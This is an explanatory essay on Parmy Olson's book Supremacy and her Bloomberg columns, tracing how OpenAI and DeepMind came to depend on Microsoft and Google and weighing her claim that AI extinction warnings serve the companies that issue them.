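# Parmy Olson on the AI labs: Supremacy and her Bloomberg Opinion columns

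## Parmy Olson's work and the terms of the debate

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, wrote *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* (2024), a history of OpenAI and DeepMind. The founders of both companies promised to build artificial intelligence for everyone's benefit but, in her account, ended up serving the interests of Microsoft and Google. In her columns, she has argued that warnings about AI wiping out humanity often help the companies that issue them. Her position has moved over time, from calling such warnings a marketing ploy in 2023 to criticising the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because its warning did not go far enough.

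Olson came to AI from business and security reporting. At Forbes magazine she covered the subprime mortgage crisis, ran the London bureau from 2008 to 2012 and then moved to San Francisco. Her first book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012), grew out of a year's research into Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers and pranksters, and followed members of its offshoot LulzSec up to their arrests. Janet Maslin of The New York Times called it "lively, startling". Quinn Norton, in Wired, thought Olson's grasp of technical detail was weak and complained that she had let a few law-breaking hackers stand for a whole movement. (*Supremacy* has a similar build: a large field seen mainly through two men.)

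Pan Macmillan's *Parmy Olson*, a biography from her British publisher, dates her writing on AI from 2016, while she was still at Forbes. She wrote two cover stories there on Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp and the falling-out that followed. She then joined The Wall Street Journal, where, according to Porchlight Books' *Parmy Olson*, she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. She was also the first to report, in 2021, that DeepMind had secretly tried to break away from Google. In her later work, she still distrusts what AI companies claim for their products and continues to ask who controls the labs.

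Olson moved to Bloomberg before the AI boom. The website Jewish World Review, which reprinted her *AI's Original Sin Is Written Into Its Training* (2026), lists earlier columns back to November 2021. Of the ten up to January 2023, one has an AI subject (facial recognition) in its headline. The rest concern Facebook, Twitter, Uber, cyber war and similar topics. Of the eleven from March 2023 onward, ten are about AI. This is one site's selection, but the shift fits the timing of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

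### Columns, reporting and reprints

In an opinion column a writer argues for a view under their own name, while in a news report the writer sets out what happened and editors try to keep the writer's opinions out. Newsday, a New York newspaper, printed the usual notice above Olson's *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), saying that the column "reflects the personal views of the author" and not necessarily those of Bloomberg or its editorial board. The author's note beside it describes her as a Bloomberg Opinion columnist covering technology and a former reporter for the Journal and Forbes.

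Olson's columns mix reporting with inference. In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, from February 2026, she quotes Boris Cherny, one of Anthropic's lead engineers, who told her that staff are there "to make AI safe". She also reports that people close to the company describe a cult-like atmosphere. These accounts are evidence, within the limits of interviews. She infers that this devotion helps Anthropic ship products faster than Google or Microsoft, but in the same column she quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby on a more ordinary cause, Anthropic's focus on a good coding tool and on business customers.

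Many people read these columns outside Bloomberg. Tribune Content Agency, a syndication service, distributes them to other outlets, and author pages such as NDTV's *Parmy Olson* in India and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Parmy Olson* in the Arab press collect the reprints. Headlines and dates change between versions. In June 2023 the Daily Herald, a newspaper in Washington state, ran *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*. The audio service Curio offered the same column as *Let's all calm down about AI's 'extinction risk'* (2023), dated 19 June. But Olson refers to a false story about a killer military drone as last week's news, and that story circulated in the first days of June, which suggests she wrote the column earlier than Curio's date. Someone who finds both versions could easily mistake them for two columns, or misjudge what she knew when she wrote.

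Readers can just as easily mistake two columns for one. Channel NewsAsia in Singapore published Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026) on 12 September, two days before the Newsday piece. The two are separate columns about the same run of news.

### The companies and the vocabulary

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and Hassabis now runs it as Google DeepMind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Microsoft has been its main corporate ally. Dario Amodei and six other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Olson writes that they thought OpenAI was too blasé about safety.

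The blogger Dubach splits Anthropic's founding idea into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should be among the leaders. The second is that if they compete on safety, their rivals will have to improve as well, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". All three companies are *frontier labs*, which build the most capable AI models.

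DeepMind and OpenAI both aimed to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. Definitions vary. A 2025 opinion piece in the South African Daily Maverick defines AGI as a system that can reason, create and apply knowledge across many domains. Olson, in her 2023 column, describes it as intelligence that "could surpass human capabilities", which overlaps with the stronger idea of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. People who talk about extinction mostly have superintelligence in mind. A company could make a great deal of money from AGI, or just from very good office software, without building superintelligence.

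One proposed route from today's systems to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with little human help. Whether this would work is disputed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea, which he traces to the 1960s, and argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. In the same month, CBS News ran an explainer with the opposite message in its headline, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026).

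*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In the second case, people could survive but have no say in what happens to them. The best-known public warning mentions only extinction. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and many others signed a twenty-two-word statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported that the signatories kept it that short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. Olson often complains that such warnings are vague, but at least some of the vagueness in this one was needed to get so many people to sign.

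Amodei (2026) gives a much longer account of the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions may not be mature enough to use it. He also warns against "doomerism", by which he partly means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. A few weeks later, Olson described him as the "high priest" of safety at Anthropic.

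### AI safety and AI ethics

Much of Olson's argument depends on a division among people who worry about AI. *AI safety* is work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, which in this debate mostly means harm from future, more powerful systems. *AI ethics* is work on the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and opacity (the difficulty of knowing why a system produced a given result). The two fields don't conflict by definition, but they became rivals for money, jobs and the attention of lawmakers.

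Olson covers the ethics side of this history in her June 2023 column. Between about 2015 and 2020, Google, Microsoft and Twitter built up teams to study how AI systems might reproduce biases against women and ethnic minorities, invade people's privacy or damage the environment. As these teams found more problems, their employers' business models increasingly looked like part of the cause. The Google researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote a 2021 paper with colleagues on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. They warned that the models could be dangerously biased against minority groups, that opacity made this worse, and that the models could be misused. Google fired both women, Olson writes, and Microsoft and Twitter later dismantled their ethics teams. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist affiliated with the University of Cambridge, told Olson how other researchers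 understood the companies' attitude: raise ethical concerns, but "do not raise the ones we don't like".

The order of events was slightly different. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over the draft, before the paper came out, and Google called her departure a resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Both departures came more than two years before the extinction statement, so it cannot have caused them. Olson's explanation, that ethics researchers were finding fault with things their employers wanted to sell, fits Google better. The cuts at Microsoft and Twitter are harder to interpret because the whole industry was laying off staff. Olson had written about the industry's layoffs in an October 2022 column that NDTV lists under the headline "Tech Layoffs Are Shooting Up".

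Meanwhile, concern about future AI was attracting investors. Olson recalls that Hassabis and Legg talked openly about existential risk when they raised money from venture capitalists such as Peter Thiel, more than a decade before her column. According to Dubach, Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, three months after Mitchell lost her job. The comparison is rough because Anthropic needed that money to build AI models, and only part of its work is safety research. Olson describes a "crisis of funding and attention" in AI ethics but gives no budget for either field, so her column does not show that one gained what the other lost.

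Some people put a speculative danger ahead of a visible one partly because of what Olson calls longtermist moral math. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and many of them multiply the size of a harm by its probability. By that reckoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive counts the same as eight million certain deaths, and that excludes the generations who would never be born. If the probability is even roughly right, biased hiring software is a much lower priority. Critics reply that nobody knows the probability, and that a large enough harm will look urgent at almost any probability one guesses.

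Researchers of present harms were among the sharpest critics of the 2023 warnings. Slashdot's *Is concern about deadly AI overblown*, a digest of a Washington Post article, quotes a team of four, including Gebru and Mitchell, who thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argues instead that a malicious or careless person with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. It adds that the industry leaders who signed the statement were also the people best placed to gather power and wealth through AI, and that the rules they proposed would further cement that power. A reader could accept both points and still think extinction possible.

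The debate has continued through several generations of AI models. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) still contrasts people harmed by generative AI today with "science fictional scenarios".

Olson sides with the ethics researchers but does not dismiss alignment research. In 2023 she wrote that she had "no issue" with computer scientists who want to align AI with human values. She suggested that transparency would serve both camps, because people can hardly control a future system if they have no practice examining present ones. That seems right, and it weakens the view that the two fields are competing for a fixed pool of resources. An auditor who can see inside a model could look for both racial bias and signs of deception. But transparency does not settle where the next grant should go or which hearing a legislature should hold first.

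### The 2024 business book award

*Supremacy* brought this argument to a wider public, helped by the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, which it won at a ceremony in London on 9 December 2024. The award goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". The Bookseller reported that Olson received £30,000 and each of the five runners-up £10,000. Komersant's *The Financial Times has chosen the best business book of the year* reports more than 600 entries. Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*, lists earlier prizes for books on Instagram, the cyber arms race and semiconductors, which makes *Supremacy* the fourth technology book to win in five years.

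The five others on the shortlist were:

- John Kay, *The Corporation in the Twenty-First Century*, on how companies change when most products are services or digital
- Michael Morris, *Tribal*, on the uses of group instincts
- Andrew Scott, *The Longevity Imperative*, on longer lives
- Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, *Unit X*, on the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley
- Daniel Susskind, *Growth: A Reckoning*, on the benefits and costs of economic growth

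Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, chaired the jury and praised the book as a "deeply reported account" that framed the development of AI as a "thrilling race". Peter Harrison, the outgoing chief executive of the investment company Schroders, called the shortlist evenly matched and the winner "timely and compelling". Modern Diplomacy's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* lists a panel of ten, including Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the economists Mohamed El-Erian and Randall Kroszner. Most of the others came from finance and business, and the panel included no AI researchers.

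The prize is good evidence that experienced business readers found the book illuminating and well told, and Khalaf's remark carries some weight as a judgement of the reporting. The jury was not asked to decide whether AI threatens humanity, or whether talk of that threat is self-serving. Andrew Hill, the Financial Times journalist who organises the award, told Roell in *The Best Business Books of 2024* that the judges do consider whether a book will last, which is a hard test for a book on AI. Hill also relayed someone else's doubt about Olson's thesis, which was that new AI companies were developing so fast that Google and Microsoft might not end up dominating the field.

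## What Supremacy says about OpenAI and DeepMind

*Supremacy* describes the same sequence of events for two founders, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman. Each wanted to build AGI for the good of humanity and thought that a company like Google or Microsoft should not control it. Both set up unusual legal structures to prevent this. Then the work became too expensive for them to fund alone, they took money from Google and Microsoft, and the structures failed. Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she would have called the book "Governance" if anyone would buy a book with such a boring title.

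In September 2024 the Taipei Times printed an essay Olson adapted from the book. In it she compares the two men with Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who fought over how to supply America with electricity. Westinghouse had the better technical standard, but Edison's much larger company, General Electric, came out ahead. The parallel is closer than she suggests, because Edison lost control of his business in the merger that created General Electric in 1892.

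### DeepMind's ethics board and its attempt to leave Google

Hassabis, a former junior chess champion, had run a games company that failed and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. Olson explained on Keen On America, Andrew Keen's interview show, that he and his co-founders needed large computers that no university would pay for, so they started DeepMind in 2010. By 2013 their most urgent problem was salaries. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had become interested in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and were offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times their pay.

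In Olson's account, DeepMind's founders accepted less money to protect their aims. Facebook offered $800 million, but Mark Zuckerberg refused their demand for an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of any AGI they built. Google offered $650 million and agreed to the board. The terms also kept DeepMind a separate entity, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile in The Economist's magazine 1843.

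Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis explains the choice differently. According to a *Book review* on the web forum LessWrong, Mallaby says Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The reviewer adds that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Both accounts could be true, but Mallaby's suggests the founders might have refused Facebook even without the safeguard that, in Olson's account, cost them $150 million.

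The ethics board's role is unclear. Olson told Keen that it "never actually happened", and in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her own summary of the book, she writes that the founders' "flimsy ethical boards" were a whitewash. Mallaby describes at least one meeting, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis regarded this as a double-cross. A board of some kind probably existed, but none of these accounts describes it overruling Google.

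When Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, its executives told DeepMind's founders that the lab could become a self-governing company within the group. The founders spent years working with lawyers on a "global interest corporation", something like a non-governmental organisation, with a charter that put human well-being and the environment first. They approached Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining its board, and some of those they asked agreed to serve. They flew the whole staff to Scotland to announce the plan. Olson found that Google had signed a term sheet, a document setting out the main terms of a deal, that promised $15 billion over ten years.

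In April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over, and Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal the next month. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a Verge article reprinted by techyes, reports Google's position that nonprofit status made no sense after it had spent so much. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019. A Google review council made up mostly of the company's senior executives was to oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind replied that it had "explored different structures" over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

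Olson writes in her essay that Google's executives were "stringing the founders along". That is a claim about their intent, and the facts she gives also fit a change of mind. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had pushed to buy DeepMind, believed in AGI and let the lab run itself. He stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Hassabis lost his ally at the top, as Olson told Keen. Term sheets seldom bind the parties to complete a deal, so Google could have meant the offer when it signed and dropped it under new management.

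### OpenAI's nonprofit and its board

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because Google had bought DeepMind. As a safeguard, they made it a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy, and they promised to work "free from financial obligations". *Book Extract*, a chapter printed in the magazine Outlook Business, describes the lab in 2017 as about two dozen researchers still trying to match DeepMind, mostly by training software to play a video game. One of them, Alec Radford, had been failing for months to get a language model to work. Then Google researchers published the transformer, the design that now underlies nearly all large language models. Google used it to understand text better, and OpenAI decided to generate text with it.

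Google had its own chatbots but held them back, according to Olson, because a good one might draw people away from its search engine and a rude one would embarrass the company. OpenAI's staff expected Google to beat them to a release at any moment. One told Olson it was like "playing with Google's toys".

Language models improved as OpenAI made them larger, which took more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019 Altman set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped what investors could earn. The first investors could take out up to a hundred times what they had put in, and only the money beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and reportedly another $10 billion in early 2023. According to Publishers Weekly, *Supremacy* (2024) presents Altman as reasoning that the sooner OpenAI built the technology, the better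 for humanity, so abandoning nonprofit status served the mission.

The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and would not explain further. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

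Ten months later, Olson wrote in her essay that Altman was likely to "neuter the nonprofit board that ensures OpenAI serves humanity's best interests". That gives the 2024 board too much credit, because most of the directors who had tried to act on that duty had gone, and their successors knew what had happened to them.

### Did the founders deceive anyone?

Olson told Hendrix that she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis, and she compares the large companies' money to a gravitational pull. When he asked whether the labs could have kept to their original aims, she said that in the world as it is, failure may always have been "the inevitable outcome".

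Cost is only part of the explanation, though, because nobody had to be the first to build AGI. Olson writes in the essay that both men wanted to be first. A lab content with a smaller role could have stayed poor and independent. Her full claim is that the founders' sincere aims and determination to win made them dependent on companies that wanted profit and growth, and that those companies got their way. She calls it a story of idealism but also of "naivety and ego". Booklist's *Book Review* (2024) emphasizes the rivalry, calling the book a tale of "competitive nature run amok".

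Some passages are harsher. Olson writes in the essay that Altman has spent seven years "twisting out of" his commitment, and in her summary of the book that he "u-turned" on his founding principles. The closing lines, which Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy* quotes, place both men among innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power". In these passages Olson blames them for giving way. She does use the phrase "misled the public" in the essay, but there she means that the companies that took control of AI misled people about their products.

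The evidence for sincerity is strong in DeepMind's case. The founders had already sold their company, and they still spent years trying to make it independent of Google. OpenAI's record is more mixed. In a January 2016 email, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to AGI, and that openness would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, during its dispute with Musk. So within weeks of the launch, and before money was the problem, OpenAI's leaders understood one of their public promises more loosely than outsiders did. Sutskever's stated reason was safety, since he feared that someone unscrupulous would use what OpenAI published. The same release supports Olson's account of cost, because it shows that OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2017 that they would need billions of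 dollars a year.

Whether the outcome was inevitable is disputed. The LessWrong reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic show that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Olson would not count OpenAI as independent, and Anthropic has taken billions from Amazon and Google, but no large company owns either of them outright. Mallaby makes the case for selling in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), arguing that Google "prints cash" while OpenAI and Anthropic still have to scramble for funds. It seems that a lab in this race could avoid a sale but not dependence on large companies for money and chips, which is a weaker claim than Olson's but better supported.

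### Unnamed sources and later books

Much of the inside story comes from unnamed sources, including all five passages in the *Book Extract* that Olson attributes to someone with inside knowledge, such as "a former OpenAI staffer". This matters most where the source had reason to favor one side. For example, former OpenAI people told her that Hassabis used to send their bosses emails boasting that he could outbid them for talent. Her named sources for the founders' early lives include Altman, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and the head of Altman's school. DeepMind's 2021 statement confirms that the company discussed other structures with Google, but the $15 billion figure rests on Olson's reporting.

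Mallaby had access at DeepMind that Olson lacked. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He also blames particular people for the race more than Olson does. In his account, Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, and Musk and Altman ended that plan by founding OpenAI. OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby may have come to share Hassabis's grievances after so much time with him, but the rumour is hard to reconcile with any theory that Microsoft's pursuit of profit set the pace.

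Two books from 2025 cover OpenAI's board crisis in more depth. For *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao conducted about 300 interviews and used internal messages and documents, although OpenAI would not cooperate. According to a summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, she says the board had formal authority, but employees, executives, investors and above all Microsoft held the actual power. The directors lost the staff's support at a company-wide meeting where they repeated their charge against Altman but would not give grounds for it. This fits Olson's thesis well, but Hao is the harsher critic. She likens the AI companies to colonial empires and says the promise to benefit humanity is one of the ways they gather power.

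Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* fits less well. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, it opens with a dinner in November 2023 at which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that apocalyptic thinking has spread inside OpenAI. Altman is confident that he has dealt with the dissidents. Hagey also reported what led to the charge about candour. Directors had learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and Sutskever had sent them a file of complaints, much of it screenshots from the technology chief, Mira Murati. If that is right, the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust what he told them. The gravitational pull Olson describes explains their later defeat but not this decision.

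### The reviews

Michael Hiltzik, the business columnist of the Los Angeles Times, made the most serious objection, that Olson does not ask whether the technology deserves such a fight. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, he praises her as a skilful biographer and calls it remarkable that she chronicled a business battle while it was still going on. But he thinks AI's potential captivated her. Researchers have been making overconfident predictions since the 1950s, he writes, and today's systems recombine what humans wrote, so the technology might fizzle out as the first dot-com boom did.

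Keen raised Hiltzik's criticism with Olson, but he described it as a complaint that she had neglected ethics. She answered that the middle of the book deals with AI ethics and that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic". Her answer is a fair defence against that complaint, but Hiltzik's criticism was about hype.

Olson partly answers Hiltzik's objection in the book. He concedes that she takes up the question about halfway through, and he quotes her describing language models as "giant prediction machines". She was also sceptical in interviews, telling Hendrix that AGI is so loosely defined that people will probably just start applying the word to something, and repeating a former insider's phrase for the whole idea, "rapture for nerds". But she can doubt the term AGI and still think the technology momentous, and Hiltzik was right that she does. Her ending calls it "some of the most transformative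 technology we have ever seen".

She has turned out to be closer to the truth than he was. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described frontier models as "advancing rapidly", and by then tools that write software or carry out long office tasks had become a main line of business for the leading labs. Olson also misjudged the pace in late 2024, when she wrote of a "recent plateauing" in what AI could do. Her argument about control would still hold if Google and Microsoft had grown more powerful by selling something overrated.

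Other reviewers accepted the thesis but questioned the storytelling. Publishers Weekly found surprisingly little direct conflict between Hassabis and Altman, apart from a tense dinner in 2020 at which Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. net.wars' *Supremacy* calls the story "a sad one", but notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was furious to find that his 5,000 AI staff lagged behind fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. Microsoft had the money, but it needed OpenAI badly, which gave Altman bargaining power.

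### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI after the book

On 29 November 2024 Olson and a colleague, Carolyn Silverman, published a column on who had gained from ChatGPT in its first two years. (The date and the second author come from PYMNTS's *Big Tech Benefits the Most as ChatGPT Turns 2*.) In the version that NDTV ran as *ChatGPTs $8 Trillion Birthday Gift To Big Tech*, they named the six biggest technology companies, whose combined market value had grown by more than $8 trillion. That figure needs some care because technology shares were near a low point in late 2022. The column's comparison of large companies with small ones also starts in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT existed.

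The trend still continued. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT launched three years ago* reports that the seven most valuable companies make up 35% of the S&P 500, up from around 20% three years earlier. The chipmaker Nvidia, which had absorbed neither lab, gained the most, with its shares rising 979%.

Olson's forecast for OpenAI was half right, in that Altman did restructure the company again. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it removed the cap on returns and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its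 safety committee can block a model's release.

On paper, the foundation has more power than a neutered board would. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The events of 2023 are also a reason to doubt that directors could use such powers against the wishes of staff and investors.

The restructuring also did not fit Olson's description of OpenAI as in effect a "product arm" for Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI has signed large contracts with Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI became a commercial company, as she expected, but one controlled more by Altman than by Microsoft.

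DeepMind's later history follows the book much more closely. Google had already merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported the merger as an effort to speed up. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a similar assurance about military uses when they sold the company. Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing the new principles, so in this case he was not simply overruled.

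In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest and DeepMind staff in London began a union drive. Olson had told Keen in November 2024 that Hassabis might well become Google's next chief executive. Instead, in August 2026, he gave up running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily work without the title of chief executive, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research freedom. Later that month,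 current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the lab had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, which some researchers thought was crowding out open-ended science.

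## Do extinction warnings serve the companies that give them?

Olson set out her suspicion most fully in a June 2023 column. She wrote that the threat of extinction had become so respectable that anyone could raise it over dinner with the in-laws and everyone would agree. She thought this was plainly absurd and very convenient for the leading AI companies.

### The 2023 column

Olson's *marketing thesis* is that extinction warnings help AI companies by making their products seem powerful. A manager who hears that the technology might one day wipe out humanity may conclude that it can certainly speed up routine work such as accounting. She thinks vague warnings work best because people fill in the details themselves and imagine an AI without limits.

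Her evidence is that DeepMind's founders spoke openly about existential risk when they raised money from Peter Thiel and others. This is weak support for a claim about customers. DeepMind had nothing to sell in 2010, and Thiel already donated to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on this danger. Talk of extinction may have persuaded him that the founders were serious, but it doesn't follow that a bank will buy more software because its makers fear it.

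The *distraction thesis* is that the same warnings draw attention and regulation away from present harms. Olson gives two examples of regulation the companies had reason to fear. The European Parliament was about to vote on the AI Act, which would force OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material it had used to develop ChatGPT. An advocacy group had also asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether OpenAI's systems were transparent and fair.

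Olson also points to the decline of the companies' ethics teams, including the departures of Gebru and Mitchell from Google, which came before the 2023 warnings. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned.

Olson's exemption for alignment researchers is fair but hard to apply, because several of the executives who give the warnings are also among the scientists she says she has no issue with. Shane Legg, one of the two DeepMind founders she uses as an example, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded the company. Dario Amodei worked on AI safety at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic.

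In her best-known challenge, Olson asks why these organisations would "build it in the first place" if they believed there was even a tiny chance of wiping out civilisation.

### Whether the executives believe it

A chief executive can sincerely fear a product and also profit from saying so, whether or not the fear is justified. So it helps to ask separately whether the warnings are sincere, whether they benefit the companies, and whether they are true. Olson's question about building challenges the executives' sincerity. Her two theses are about how the warnings benefit the companies, and could hold even if every executive were sincere.

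The most direct reply to this criticism comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In his opening summary of the critics, he describes both of Olson's theses without naming her, and a third that he calls the most popular, *regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture is an industry's success in shaping rules to suit its leading firms, which here would mean persuading governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI. He thinks all three theses are "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a business plan.

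The second of these arguments is the strongest, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion of how to reduce the risk from superintelligence (the transcript runs to 62 pages). In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped the labs could cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept coming back to "How do we win?" Amodei is unlikely to have spent years arguing with his own employer about a danger he was inventing to sell software.

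DeepMind's early history also supports Alexander here. Olson uses it to show that talk of danger brings in money, but the founders believed in the danger before they had any product to advertise.

Sam Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote this before OpenAI opened that December, but by May he was proposing the lab to Elon Musk, who already thought much the same and became its most important early donor.

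Altman's email to Musk that month, which came out years later in their legal dispute, contains an answer to Olson's question. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided that almost certainly nobody could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A person who believes this can fear the technology and build it without contradiction. The longtermist arithmetic Olson mentions also allows building it, provided the careful builder really lowers the risk. That condition is the argument's weak point, because OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, Anthropic's founders later reasoned this way about OpenAI, and each new lab made the race faster. The position is suspiciously convenient, as Olson's question shows, but that doesn't prove anyone is lying.

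People who left the labs are better witnesses, because speaking out could cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander is not a neutral judge of him, since the two later wrote the forecast *AI 2027* together. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the warnings were no "marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, the public warnings are milder than the private ones, whereas an advertiser would exaggerate them.

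Some of the critics now accept that the belief is sincere. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect magazine, the science writer Philip Ball says the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and has done it so well that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists let the people who build AI decide what the debate is about. On the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter could only say "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

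Ball is persuasive about the interviewers. His claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, because he also points out that the warnings are old. He names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI, among those who gave them. It would be more accurate to say that the companies took over an existing idea and gave it a much larger audience.

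### What other AI researchers think

Alexander bases his claim about outside experts on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, ran the survey and asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Over half put the chance at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

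The survey assigns three versions of the question at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. One is the general question above, another adds a limit of 100 years, and the third asks about the same outcome as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

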